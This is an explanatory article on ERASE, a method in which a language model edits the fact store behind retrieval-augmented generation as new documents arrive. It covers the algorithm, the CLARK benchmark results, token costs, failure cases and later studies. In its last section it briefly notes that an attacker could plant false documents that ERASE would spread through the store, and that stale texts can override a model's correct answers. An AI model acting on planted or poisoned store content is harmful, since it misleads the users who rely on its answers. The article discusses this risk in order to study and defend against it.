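# ERASE: Belinda Z. Li and colleagues' method for keeping a language model's external knowledge up to date

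## How stored facts go stale and how ERASE edits them

ERASE, short for Enhancing Retrieval Augmentation with Self-consistent Editing, is a method for keeping the text store behind a language model up to date. Each time a new document arrives, a language model reviews the stored facts that the document may affect and keeps each one, rewrites it or marks it false. Most comparable systems add the new document without changing what is already stored. Six researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, with Belinda Z. Li as first author, posted the method in June 2024 and published it the next year in the Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERASE beats ordinary retrieval on streams of news and simulated conversation, though not where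 a change has to be inferred from several texts.

### Language models and the text stores behind them

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes by repeatedly choosing a continuation and adding it to the text. Its knowledge of the world is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which normally stay fixed once training ends. Llama-3-8B, one of the two main models in the ERASE experiments, learned from text up to March 2023, so its weights contain nothing about an election held in 2024.

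Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around this by keeping text outside the model, in a knowledge base. When a question comes in, a search step picks out the entries that look relevant and passes them to the model with the question. The search usually compares embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a separate, smaller model computes from pieces of text. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. To compare two texts, the system computes the inner product of their lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A high value means that the texts are close in subject.

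How closely a sentence matches the subject of a search has little to do with whether it is true. In an example from Li and colleagues, a knowledge base contains the sentence that Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland. After she dies, an article about the accession of Charles III is added. A search for Scotland's head of state may well return the older sentence, and may even rank it above the article, which need not mention Scotland. The sentence about the Queen is now a stale fact, meaning that it was true when it was stored but a later event made it false. Adding documents doesn't remove stale facts, so they accumulate in a store that only grows.

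### How much harm a stale passage does

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from outdated passages with questions built from changes between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. Each answer earned 1 point if correct, 0 if the model admitted that it did not know, and −1 if wrong, with the total given as a percentage. Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.7 when given the current passage and two passages that were on topic but useless. When an outdated passage replaced one of the useless ones, its score fell to 67.0, and that of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.5 to 48.2. The scores fell even though the current passage contained the right answer, every passage carried its date, and the models were instructed to prefer the latest information.

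Improving search did not solve the problem for Li and colleagues. Their search engine returned an outdated document among its top five results for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%. When they made it discount older documents, outdated ones still appeared for half of the questions, and current ones appeared for only 70%.

An outdated text can also override what a model already knows. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly unaided and then showed it one outdated text. With no instruction to trust the text, a Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37%. Each figure rests on only about fifty questions, but when they told models to follow the text, the effect appeared in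 every combination of model and subject they tried.

Their follow-up is more relevant to ERASE. In 50 cases, they kept the old text fixed and changed only the date on which the model had to answer, so that the text was valid on one date and outdated on the other. Dates alone changed the answers little. When the prompt explicitly stated when the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less. Stating when a fact stopped being valid therefore helps much more than giving a publication date, at least with large models. ERASE records this information whenever it marks a fact false.

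### Other ways to update a model

Retraining on new text is the most general remedy, but it takes a great deal of computation and can make the model lose old knowledge. Much research on continual learning tries to prevent that loss. Model editing, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, takes less computation. Li and colleagues observe that these methods reliably change the fact itself but miss many of its implications. Other evaluations have found worse results. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that the editing method ROME succeeded on 95.5% of edits in one question set under the usual evaluation, but on 58.5% under conditions closer to real use. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EtCon*, found that most editing methods also degrade abilities the model had before the edit.

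One can also skip retrieval, put the entire record into the model's input, both old and new statements, and let the model work out what currently holds. Models can now read very long inputs, but tracking changes in them is harder than finding a passage. In *LEAPS* (2026), recall stayed fairly steady as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), but the tracking of changing states declined. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two frontier reasoning models logs of 2,048 operations and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, while both got all 40 right from a snapshot of the current state. These logs were hard because they contained long chains of dependent moves. On a simpler task, in which one value changed 256 times, GPT-5 and Gemini made no mistakes. Still,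 the contrast between log and snapshot is the best argument for trying, as ERASE does, to work out the current state once and store the result.

### The algorithm

An entry in ERASE's knowledge base is a pair (f, H), where f is a short factual sentence in ordinary English and H is its history, a list [(τ₀, v₀), (τ₁, v₁), …] in which each τ is a date and each v records whether f counted as true or false on that date. Li and colleagues chose sentences over a database of subject–relation–object links because such structure is hard to build and can lose information. Using sentences also lets a person read every edit. They acknowledge that if someone feeds in a false document, the false claim spreads through the store the same way a true one does.

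When a document d with date τ arrives, ERASE retrieves existing facts, updates them and then adds new ones.

**Retrieval.** An embedding model E turns the document and every stored fact into vectors, and the system ranks the facts by the inner product E(d)·E(f). In the experiments, E was GTR, a model with 770 million parameters, and only facts scoring above 0.7 moved to the next step. To save computation, the system searches once using an embedding of the whole document, rather than once for each claim in it. Li and colleagues state that this step assumes the facts most in need of editing are those most similar to the document. This is often true, but a fact can depend on an event without resembling the report of it, and such facts were a main source of error.

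**Labelling.** The language model then sees the document once for each retrieved fact. The prompt describes the fact as previously true, and the model must summarize what has changed, reason briefly and choose one of three labels:

- *Reinforce*, if the document makes the fact more likely. For "Mary works in a warehouse", a document about Mary coming home from sorting packages at UPS would do. ERASE appends (true, τ) to the history.
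- *No change*, if the document has no bearing on the fact, as when Mary goes for a jog. The entry stays as it is.
- *Make false*, if the document makes the fact less likely, as when the warehouse fires Mary.

The model can apply the last label without a strict contradiction and *reinforce* without strict proof. But under the prompt's default, the model should assume that a fact still holds if nothing in the document contradicts it.

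**Rewriting.** ERASE next has the model try to rewrite each fact labelled *make false* into a true one, using the document and the retrieved facts that are still true. The model either returns a new sentence or replies that no rewrite is possible. Sometimes the rewrite keeps the part of a fact that is still true. If the store holds "Mary and Bob work at UPS" and UPS fires Mary, the model can keep "Bob works at UPS". In other cases the model combines the document with an older fact to reach a conclusion that neither contains alone, which Li and colleagues call a multi-hop edit.

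If no rewrite is possible, ERASE keeps the sentence in the store and appends (false, τ) to its history, which then shows when the sentence held and when it stopped. Li and colleagues use the word "deleting" in summarizing the method, which is misleading about this stage. A successful rewrite removes more, because it replaces both the old sentence and its history with a new entry whose only record is (true, τ).

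**Extraction.** Finally, the model lists the facts in the document itself. The prompt requires each fact to be true now and written as a simple sentence that makes sense on its own, with names instead of pronouns. ERASE adds each fact to the store as a new entry.

Answering a question afterwards works much as in any RAG system. ERASE retrieves facts that score above 0.7 against the question and puts them into the prompt, each followed by its history in brackets, along with the date for which the answer should hold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe this stage as retrieving true facts in the first version of the paper, but the published version drops that description and mentions no filter against facts marked false. The prompt may well include, for example, a sentence with a note that it became false in June. It also includes an instruction to answer "given the above statements are true",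 which fits badly with histories that may mark some of those statements as false. Whether a model gives more weight to the histories or the instruction probably depends on the model.

### Mary changes jobs

Li and colleagues give an example in their appendix that uses every part of the method. The store holds two facts, "Mary is coworkers with Bob" and "Quinn works at Amazon". A new document contains the news that Mary has moved to Amazon. Suppose the first fact dates from January, the second from March, and the document from 1 June.

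ERASE has to retrieve both facts. The sentence about Bob mentions Mary, as the document does, and the sentence about Quinn mentions the same employer as the document, so both have a fair chance of scoring above the threshold.

In the labelling pass, the model should mark "Mary is coworkers with Bob" as *make false*. The document does not contradict this fact, since Bob might have moved to Amazon too, but the label only requires that the document make the fact less likely. "Quinn works at Amazon" gets *no change*.

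In the rewriting pass, the model revises the sentence about Bob. It can now infer from the document and the fact about Quinn that Mary and Quinn work for the same company, so it changes the entry to "Mary is coworkers with Quinn". The extraction step then adds "Mary works at Amazon", which comes directly from the document.

| Stored sentence | History before the document | History after it |
|---|---|---|
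| Mary is coworkers with Bob | true in January | entry replaced |
| Quinn works at Amazon | true in March | true in March |
| Mary is coworkers with Quinn | none | true on 1 June |
| Mary works at Amazon | none | true on 1 June |

A user who asks in July who Mary's coworkers are should now get Quinn. Plain RAG would probably have retrieved the old sentence about Bob. To answer correctly, it would also have had to retrieve the fact about Quinn and draw the inference each time someone asked.

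The example also shows a limit of the design. A user who asks in July whom Mary worked with in February can't find the answer in the store, because the rewrite has removed the only record. If the model had replied that no rewrite was possible, the store would still contain the sentence about Bob, marked true in January and false from June, which would answer the question. A model that is better at rewriting therefore removes more of this kind of history.

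ERASE is also limited in what it can infer. It added the conclusion about Quinn to the store only because it had to rewrite a false sentence about Bob. If the store had held nothing about Mary's coworkers, no step would have produced that conclusion, since ERASE extracts only what the document itself contains. And if Amazon employed Quinn, Tom and Ada, a single rewritten sentence might name one of them or all three, depending on what the search had found and how the model phrased the sentence.

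### Does the editing pay for itself?

This process takes far more computation than just storing a document. Li and colleagues report that with Mixtral-8x7B on simulated conversations, a typical insertion uses 42,000 tokens and a typical query uses 1,700. Insertions use so many because the model rereads the new text for every fact it checks. A conversation in their data has about 11,000 tokens and arrives in twelve chunks, so each chunk has about 900 tokens. Reading one chunk a few dozen times would use about 42,000.

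Li and colleagues defend the editing step by arguing that reasoning about consistency has to happen at some point, and that doing it once, when a document arrives, takes less computation than repeating it for every question. The obvious alternative is full context, which puts the whole conversation into the prompt each time and uses an average of 7,300 tokens per query. ERASE uses 5,600 fewer tokens per query, so after eight queries it has saved more than the 42,000 tokens that editing uses per insertion.

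ERASE saves fewer tokens on Li and colleagues' own conversation data than they first reported. In a footnote to the 2024 version, they estimated that answering every question would take 102 million tokens with full context and 28 million with ERASE. The full-context total matches 100 conversations with 140 questions each, at 7,300 tokens a question. The ERASE total is correct only if each conversation needs a single insertion, but the same footnote gives 42,000 tokens per chunk, and each conversation has twelve chunks. With 1,200 insertions, the total rises to about 74 million, so ERASE saves roughly a quarter of the tokens instead of nearly three quarters. The published version omits these totals.

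Two other things favour a maintained store. The full-context prompt grows with every new chunk, while the retrieved facts take up about the same space. On a longer record, the store would therefore break even sooner, provided that insertions do not become more expensive at the same rate. *You don't need long context* (2026) also points out that a model generates text more slowly and needs more memory as its input lengthens, and a flat price per token does not reflect this.

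Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, provide some direct evidence on accuracy from a different task, in which models used an access log to decide whether a service currently held a permission. With 256 events, gpt-oss-120b did almost as well from the raw log as from a maintained summary of the current state. With 1,024 events, it scored 0.87 from the log and 0.99 from the summary, which used about a twentieth of the tokens. This result supports maintaining a current state more than it supports ERASE's way of doing so, because the model in their system only parsed each log line and fixed rules made the updates. When two smaller models applied the updates themselves, accuracy after 256 events fell below 60%. ERASE also relies on the model for all of its updating.

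Li and colleagues estimate that, for the web as a whole, queries would use a thousand times as many tokens as insertions. They multiply Google's 8.5 billion daily searches by 1,700 tokens, and 252,000 new websites a day by 42,000. But a new website may hold hundreds of pages, and the count leaves out the articles that newspapers add to their existing sites every day. Even so, at 42,000 tokens per insertion, it would take some 344 million new documents a day for insertions to use as many tokens as queries. The thousandfold ratio itself means little, though, because the figure for insertions comes from small stores about a handful of invented people. In a store the size of the web, many more facts would score above 0.7 for any given document, so each insertion would use more tokens. In any case, the ratio that matters to someone running such a system is the one for their own store. An archive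 that takes in hundreds of reports a week and answers ten questions would use far more tokens on insertions than on queries.

ERASE never breaks even with plain RAG on token use. Plain RAG only computes an embedding for each new document, and its queries use about as many tokens as those of ERASE, so ERASE never recovers the 42,000 tokens it uses per insertion. Spreading them over more queries reduces the overhead, but it takes about 250 queries per insertion to bring it down to a tenth of the tokens each query uses. The conversation data has a little under twelve questions per insertion, and at that rate ERASE uses roughly three times as many tokens as plain RAG. Whether the extra tokens are worthwhile depends on how many more questions ERASE answers correctly.

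## The authors' experiments on changing news and conversations

Li and colleagues tested ERASE on CLARK (Continual Learning And Revising Knowledge), a benchmark they built in which a system reads dated text in order and answers questions whose correct answers change along the way. Most earlier benchmarks of this kind included dates but not the documents behind the changes, so a higher score could reflect a fuller set of documents rather than a better method. CLARK supplies the documents, so all systems read the same text. One part uses real news and the other uses simulated conversations.

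### Real changes from Wikidata

The news part starts from Wikidata, a public database of facts with start and end dates. Each fact is stored as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Elizabeth II, position held, monarch of the United Kingdom". Li and colleagues searched for triples whose subject was in an English-speaking country and had at least two different objects for the same relation between November 2021 and April 2024, and found 1,174.

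They then hired 680 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to find and check an article for each triple. The article had to date from a time when the fact was true, imply the fact in its main text and not mention the fact that later replaced it. A second person checked each choice, and then a language model did. 1,149 articles passed all three checks. There are fewer articles than triples because some articles report several changes.

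The correct answer changes when the system reads the article with the new fact, not when the event happened, so no system loses points for news it hasn't read yet. But the articles don't always mention that something has changed. The instructions to annotators give an example of a good source for Emad Mostaque being head of the company Stability AI, an article about an image generator that quotes him and gives his title, and call a report that he planned to resign a bad source. An article about his successor might also give only the new name and title, and ERASE would have to infer that the stored sentence about Mostaque had become false.

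Li and colleagues produced 1,409 questions by putting names into templates such as "Who is the CEO of …?" and "Is … a member of …?". The questions cover ten relations, but very unevenly. Of the 533 pairs of subject and relation, 284 concern which sports team someone belongs to and 164 concern which government position someone holds. The other eight relations share 85 pairs, only one of which concerns membership of a political party. A good score on CLARK's news therefore mostly means keeping track of athletes and politicians.

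The published breakdown of the triples also contains an error, since its rows add up to 940, not 1,174. The sports row is probably wrong. It lists 382 triples for 284 pairs, but 284 pairs with at least two objects each would give at least 568. The row below it also lists 382, so someone may have copied the number by mistake. Changing the sports figure to 616 would correct the total.

### Invented lives

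For each conversation, Li and colleagues simulated a world of 10 people and 5 companies, and gave the people random jobs and family ties. The world then changes at random, one event at a time, and the events that can happen next depend only on its current state. Someone may change jobs, change spouses, adopt a child or take up a hobby, or a job may get a new salary or new hours. Each event changes several facts. If Bob leaves Microsoft for Google, he gets new coworkers, and the list of coworkers changes for everyone else at both companies.

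Two language models play two of the people and talk in twelve chunks, separated in time. An event occurs between every other chunk, and the characters then discuss it. In the 50 single-hop conversations, they mention every consequence of the event in the same chunk. In the 50 multi-hop conversations, they mention only the event, such as Mary's move to Amazon, and the facts needed to work out its consequences appear in earlier chunks.

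Three of the authors checked three conversations by hand and got 95% of 1,008 questions right. A system that scores in the high 80s is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

Using invented people also means that no model can know the answers from training, whereas models can already know some of the news. Llama-3-8B's training text covers more than half of the period the news comes from, and the prompt allows the model to use what it already knows. Li and colleagues did not test the models without a text store, so the news scores include an unknown number of answers that the models knew from training.

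### The systems compared

The two main models were Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-8B. In each ERASE run, the same model edited the store and answered the questions. Li and colleagues compared ERASE with three other systems:

- Plain RAG stores the articles or conversation chunks as passages and retrieves them.
- Fact-RAG extracts short facts with the same prompt as ERASE but never edits them, so the gap between it and ERASE measures the effect of editing.
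- Full context, which they ran only with Mixtral, can hold up to 32,000 tokens of dated text.

All systems could reason briefly before answering. For the retrieval systems, Li and colleagues limited the input to 4,096 tokens for news and 2,048 for conversations, partly to save computation and partly to simulate a record too long to fit in the input. This limit probably puts plain RAG at the greatest disadvantage. Its passages can take up half the input, so sometimes only one or two fit, whereas Fact-RAG and ERASE can show the model dozens of sentences from different dates.

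Li and colleagues asked the systems questions after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the changes in the news stream, and after every chunk of a conversation. Each time, the answers to about half of the questions had changed. Incomplete answers got no credit, so a system failed a question about all of Liam's siblings if it named only three of the four.

The news questions were multiple choice, and the options were all the answers that were correct at any point in the stream. This is a sensible way to catch outdated answers, but it leaves few options. There are 1,174 triples for 533 pairs, so a typical question about a changed fact has two options, and guessing would be right nearly half the time.

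### Results on news

Li and colleagues present the news results as curves. All systems became less accurate as the stream went on and outdated text built up, but ERASE did better than the others, especially late in the stream. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues put its final lead over plain RAG at 13 points with Mixtral and about 6 with Llama-3. They don't give the size of its lead over Fact-RAG, but ERASE finished ahead with both models, which suggests that editing helped and not just the switch to short facts.

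ERASE also beat full context on news, but this is little evidence of how it would compare with a model that read every article. At 500 tokens each, the 1,149 articles would total about 575,000 tokens, and Mixtral would have room for only the latest 64, so it had to answer questions about two and a half years of news from a small part of the record.

### Results on conversations

The conversations fit into Mixtral's input, so the comparison with full context is fair for them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of times the answer had changed. The figure after each ± is the standard error, which indicates how much a score might vary with another sample of questions.

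| Questions | Mixtral, plain RAG | Mixtral, Fact-RAG | Mixtral, ERASE | Mixtral, full context | Llama-3, plain RAG | Llama-3, Fact-RAG | Llama-3, ERASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop, no change | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 82.7 ± 0.8 | 82.0 ± 0.8 | 88.8 ± 0.6 | 84.4 ± 0.7 | 82.6 ± 0.8 | 82.0 ± 0.8 |
| Single-hop, 1 change | 56.7 ± 1.8 | 51.5 ± 1.8 | 59.1 ± 1.8 | 71.6 ± 1.6 | 57.8 ± 1.8 | 62.6 ± 1.7 | 65.3 ± 1.7 |
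| Single-hop, 2 or more | 50.9 ± 3.2 | 52.7 ± 3.1 | 57.9 ± 3.1 | 75.7 ± 2.4 | 55.2 ± 3.1 | 62.0 ± 3.0 | 65.2 ± 2.9 |
| Multi-hop, no change | 84.5 ± 0.8 | 81.8 ± 0.8 | 81.5 ± 0.8 | 88.4 ± 0.6 | 83.6 ± 0.8 | 81.2 ± 0.8 | 81.0 ± 0.8 |
| Multi-hop, 1 change | 20.9 ± 1.4 | 18.0 ± 1.3 | 20.1 ± 1.4 | 43.2 ± 1.7 | 22.2 ± 0.1 | 26.4 ± 1.6 | 26.5 ± 0.2 |
| Multi-hop, 2 or more | 20.0 ± 2.3 | 30.2 ± 2.7 | 27.2 ± 2.6 | 54.3 ± 2.8 | 26.8 ± 2.6 | 32.1 ± 2.8 | 31.7 ± 2.7 |

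The errors of 0.1 and 0.2 for Llama-3 are probably misprints, since the others in that row lie between 1.3 and 1.7. The last row for each half consists almost entirely of answers that changed twice, because only 27 questions in the whole set have answers that changed three times or more.

In the abstract, Li and colleagues report that ERASE improves on plain RAG by 7–13% for Mixtral and 6–10% for Llama-3, by which they mean percentage points. The 13 and the 6 are the final news results, while the 7 and the 10 come from single-hop questions whose answers changed at least twice. These ranges leave out the larger group of questions whose answers changed once, where ERASE gained 7.5 points with Llama-3 but only 2.4 with Mixtral. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 2.5 points, so the Llama-3 gain is unlikely to be chance but the Mixtral gain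 could easily be. Because all systems answered the same questions, a question-by-question comparison might give a smaller standard error. Li and colleagues mark some scores as significantly best but don't say which test they used.

Comparing ERASE with Fact-RAG, which stores short facts without editing them, separates the effect of editing from that of storing facts. On single-hop questions with one change, Llama-3 scored 57.8 with plain RAG, 62.6 with Fact-RAG and 65.3 with ERASE, so nearly two thirds of the improvement came from storing short facts. With Mixtral, storing facts lowered the score from 56.7 to 51.5, and editing raised it to 59.1. Editing therefore added 2.7 points for Llama-3 and 7.6 for Mixtral, and only the Mixtral gain is clearly larger than its margin of error. With two or more changes, editing added 3.2 points for Llama-3 and 5.2 for Mixtral. These four gains are reasonable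 evidence that editing helps when the text states a change outright, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

On facts that had not changed, ERASE scored 2.4 to 4.0 points below plain RAG. Fact-RAG already showed most of this loss, and editing added less than a point to it. Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the extraction step, in which the model may paraphrase a passage badly.

Newer systems have a similar problem. In *ContextFact*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a more recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, the complete memory that each of seven systems had built from long conversations, so poor search could not cause any errors. On questions that need only one piece of evidence, the model was less accurate with each of the seven memories than with the original dialogue. The memories may have left out details or separated statements that made sense only together, though the model may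 also have used them badly. Huang and colleagues also found that, with the same amount of text in the prompt, facts stored with their context worked better overall than the same facts split into atomic statements. ERASE's extraction prompt asks for this kind of splitting, so keeping more context in each entry might recover some of the loss. But it could also make entries harder to edit, since more would be partly true and partly false.

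Whether ERASE beats plain RAG in practice depends on how often people ask about things that have changed. If a share p of the questions concerns single-hop facts that changed once and the rest concern facts that did not change, Llama-3 does better with ERASE when the gain on changed facts, 7.5p, is greater than the loss on unchanged ones, 2.4(1 − p). This happens when p is above about 24%. With Mixtral, p has to exceed 62.5% because the gain is smaller and the loss larger. In CLARK, the share is about half. In many real uses it would be much lower, though ERASE would compare better with RAG if the store had many outdated entries, like the one in the news test.

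**Multi-hop changes.** Editing made no clear difference when a model had to infer the change. With Llama-3, ERASE and Fact-RAG were within half a point of each other. With Mixtral, ERASE was 2.1 points ahead after one change and 3.0 behind after two or more, but both differences are within the margin of error. ERASE and Fact-RAG both beat plain RAG in the same three of the four comparisons, so the advantage came from storing facts. The lack of a clear benefit from editing is disappointing because the rewriting step is supposed to make such inferences in advance, as in the example of Mary and Quinn.

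Mixtral scored higher with the whole conversation in its prompt than with ERASE, by 12.5 points on single-hop questions with one change and by 23.1 points on the corresponding multi-hop questions. It still answered only 43.2% of those multi-hop questions correctly, so the model had trouble with the inference as well as the search.

Li and colleagues call full context a skyline, a score for the other systems to aim at, but it isn't a strict upper limit. When Huang and colleagues gave models only the sessions that contained the evidence for a question, accuracy on questions about dates or several sessions was 4.6 to 17.4 points higher than with the full history. A store that reliably returned the right facts might do better than full context too. On conversations of 11,000 tokens, ERASE scored well below full context, so anyone with a record that short would have got more correct answers by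 putting all of it, unedited, into the prompt.

### Self-RAG and the memory of old facts

In one of two further tests on the news data, Li and colleagues combined ERASE with Self-RAG, a retrieval method in which the model critiques what it has retrieved. With Llama-2, Self-RAG answered 36.8% of questions correctly at the end of the stream on its own and 47.9% with ERASE's store. The run time fell from 44 minutes 15 seconds to 6 minutes 41 seconds.

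The 11-point gain shows that a better store can help even when the model checks its sources, but it doesn't show how much editing contributed, because Li and colleagues didn't run Self-RAG with unedited facts. Short facts could account for some of the gain in accuracy and probably for most of the gain in speed, since the model has less text to assess. The run time almost certainly leaves out building the store, because updating and answering took a few hours in the main experiments. The scores are also low. If the questions had the same multiple-choice form as in the main test, guessing would have done about as well as the better system. Llama-2 may have had trouble with the answer format or kept choosing outdated answers.

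The other test measured forgetting. Mixtral answered questions about the start of the news stream, first using the store from that time, then using the store from the end of the stream. Accuracy fell 27 points with plain RAG, from 85.1% to 58.2%, and 21 points with ERASE, from 85.9% to 64.8%.

ERASE's advantage here is somewhat surprising, since every successful rewrite removes the old sentence and its history. The dates on facts it marked false instead of rewriting may have made up for this. Or a prompt full of short facts may be more likely to include an old one than a prompt with two long passages. Fact-RAG would then have the same advantage, but Li and colleagues did not include it in this test. Both tested systems also failed to recall a great deal, so neither would be a safe choice for someone who needs to know what was true two years ago.

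### Later models

Llama-2 and Mixtral date from 2023 and Llama-3 from 2024, so the absolute scores don't indicate how well a current model would edit a store or read a long conversation. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, rebuilt ERASE with newer models and got much higher scores on another benchmark. The comparisons between systems may also be outdated, because they depend on how well the model handles long or contradictory text.

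In a more recent benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly as they read a long text in which the answers changed 4.7 times on average, far more often than in CLARK. Some texts were synthetic and others were novels. With all the preceding text in its prompt, Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest full-context model on the synthetic texts, got 66.3% on those and 75.5% on the novels. With plain RAG, it got 51.3% and 74.0%. The older Qwen2.5-7B, which is close to Llama-3-8B in size, did better with RAG on both, rising from 24.7% to 32.4% on the synthetic texts and from 33.9% to 40.2% on the novels.

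Retrieval thus helped the small model and hurt the large one, although the pattern was less regular among the other models. Full context is probably a stronger alternative to ERASE today than in 2024, including on news, since some current models can take 575,000 tokens as input. But even Gemini 3 Pro was wrong about a third of the time on the synthetic texts, and Kim and colleagues found that systems that maintain a memory did better than plain RAG when answers changed often.

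## Where ERASE fails, and what later tests by others found

Li and colleagues examined thirty questions that ERASE got wrong with Llama-3-8B at the end of the news stream to find which step had failed. In 8 cases, the largest group, the search missed stored facts that a new article should have changed. In 7 cases, the model reasoned badly over the facts it had when answering. The extraction step missed a fact in 6 cases, the search failed at question time in 6, and 6 had other causes. The counts total 33, so some errors presumably had more than one cause. The published percentages range from 30% to 40%, which matches a total of 20 errors rather than 30, so the counts are a better guide.

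The difference between 8 and 6 errors is too small to rank the causes with any confidence, but the errors are spread over the whole process. Even a perfect search at editing time would have left at least 22 of the thirty. Li and colleagues traced none of the errors to the model inventing something while extracting or editing. That is reassuring, though with a sample of thirty the true share could still be as high as about 10%.

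### Katie's salary and Olivia's hours

Li and colleagues also describe two typical failures from the multi-hop conversations.

In the first, Katie tells Olivia that she has become a library assistant at the Central Public Library. The search finds the stored salary and hours for that job, $80,000 and 9 to 17, along with sentences about other people's jobs, including two about a medical assistant called Rachel. It misses the sentences that give Katie's old salary as $100,000 and her old hours as 10 to 15, and the one that names Diana and Liam as her coworkers. ERASE has the information to write the correct salary, but it never checks the old one. When someone later asks what Katie earns, the search does return the old sentence, and the model uses it.

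This probably happens because a chat about a library job resembles other sentences about library jobs more than a sentence about Katie's pay, but a question about Katie's salary matches that sentence almost word for word. ERASE therefore has difficulty finding outdated facts of this kind when it edits the store, but finds them easily when it answers a question. A similarity threshold below 0.7 would catch more of them, but the model would have to check more facts for every new document.

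In the second case, Olivia has become a safety officer at the Urban Development Project, and ERASE correctly retrieves the sentence that she works from 9 to 17 at her job. The conversation contains nothing about her schedule, so the model chooses *no change*. Li and colleagues count this as an error because the model should have flagged the hours and passed them to the rewriting step. But the model was following its prompt, which tells it to assume that a fact still holds if nothing contradicts it. *Make false* might not have been better, since many jobs run from 9 to 17 and Olivia's new one may too. Her hours are now unknown, and ERASE has no label for that.

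### Implied changes in other systems

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure on a larger scale, though not with ERASE. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios in which a user's remark undermines an earlier one without openly contradicting it. In the simpler type, both remarks concern the same thing, as when someone who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the harder type, like the case of Katie's salary, a change in one thing affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

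Chao and colleagues placed the two remarks in up to 150,000 tokens of mostly unrelated conversation and tested each scenario in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact was still true, then made a request that assumed it was (a maintenance plan for the daily bike ride), and finally made an ordinary request that depended on it (a commute plan for the week).

Of the models tested with the whole conversation in the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 55.2% right overall. When asked directly, it recognized the change in 92% of the simpler cases and 69% of the harder ones. When the request assumed the old fact was still true, it objected in only 30% of the simpler cases and 14% of the harder ones. Some of the harder cases are debatable. In one, a user who lives in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the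 user no longer lives there, though the user might be on holiday.

Five existing memory systems, all running on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, scored between 5.1% and 17.8%. The best of them, LightMem, looks up related entries when new information arrives and checks whether they need updating, much as ERASE does. The outdated entry was among the three it looked up in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those entries for an update, so it corrected about 2% of the entries it should have. In most of its failures, as with Olivia's hours, the system found the old fact but left it unchanged, so better search would not have helped.

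Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMEM, also edits its memory when new information arrives, but it addresses both of ERASE's failures. It sorts memories by area of life and, after a change, checks the other areas likely to be affected. For example, if someone moves home, it checks what it has stored about their commute. It can also mark a memory as unresolved, and when a question assumes something outdated, it blocks the assumption. CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8.7% when the same model read the conversation directly.

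This is good evidence that editing when new information arrives can handle implied changes if the search isn't limited to similar text. But the people who built CUPMEM also wrote the benchmark, and its score combines the effects of better editing and better handling of questions. CUPMEM also did much worse on ordinary requests, scoring 32% in the simpler cases and 43% in the harder ones, compared with Gemini's 71% and 55%.

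### Noise, planted facts and too much rewriting

Li and colleagues expect that any editing method will catch more outdated facts if it acts on weaker evidence, but will also damage more true ones. They also warn that a language model may write false information into the store, and that such errors may compound as the number of documents and edits grows beyond tens of thousands. Their news stream had 1,149 articles, so their experiments provide little evidence about what happens at that scale.

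Later work suggests the concern is justified, at least for rewriting. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared several ways of maintaining a memory over up to 400 updates. Repeatedly rewriting entries in place itself did damage, while deleting entries helped.

*AtomMem* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on facts from long conversations, using three versions of its system. One never edited its facts, one rewrote a fact only when new information contradicted it (301 times), and one rewrote a fact whenever new information changed or extended it (959 times). Rewriting only on contradiction gave the best results on every measure, and the looser policy did worse than no editing on most of them. ERASE falls somewhere between the two rewriting policies, since it rewrites only facts labelled *make false* but applies that label to facts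 that have merely become less likely. Loosening the label further to catch cases like Olivia's could easily make the results worse overall.

A rewrite can also mislead by distorting a fact rather than inventing one. In an example from *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a model turned a woman's plan to build an academy into a statement that she was already building it. Replacing correct entries with distorted ones raised three models' failure rates on later tasks by 84 to 93 percentage points. In ERASE's extraction step, a model could easily make the same mistake with a plan or a rumour.

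ERASE spreads false claims as readily as true ones, so an attacker could plant false ones deliberately. Li and colleagues suggest vetting each article. They also point out that a person can inspect every edit and fix mistakes, and that the corrections then spread too. This is an advantage over changing a model's weights, where nobody can read the edit. But a busy store would soon produce more edits than one person could check, and undoing a bad rewrite would require a separate log of the replaced sentences.

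People can also start the corrections. In *STACKFEED*, Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) used part of CLARK's news to test a system that relies on an expert. When the model gets a question wrong, the expert supplies the right answer, and language models then edit the articles responsible. With 138 articles, accuracy on 60 new questions rose from 26.3% to 37.3%, or by about seven questions. On the questions the expert had answered, the system still got only 13.8% right after the edits. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the search often failed to match the questions to the edited documents, which is also a common problem for ERASE.

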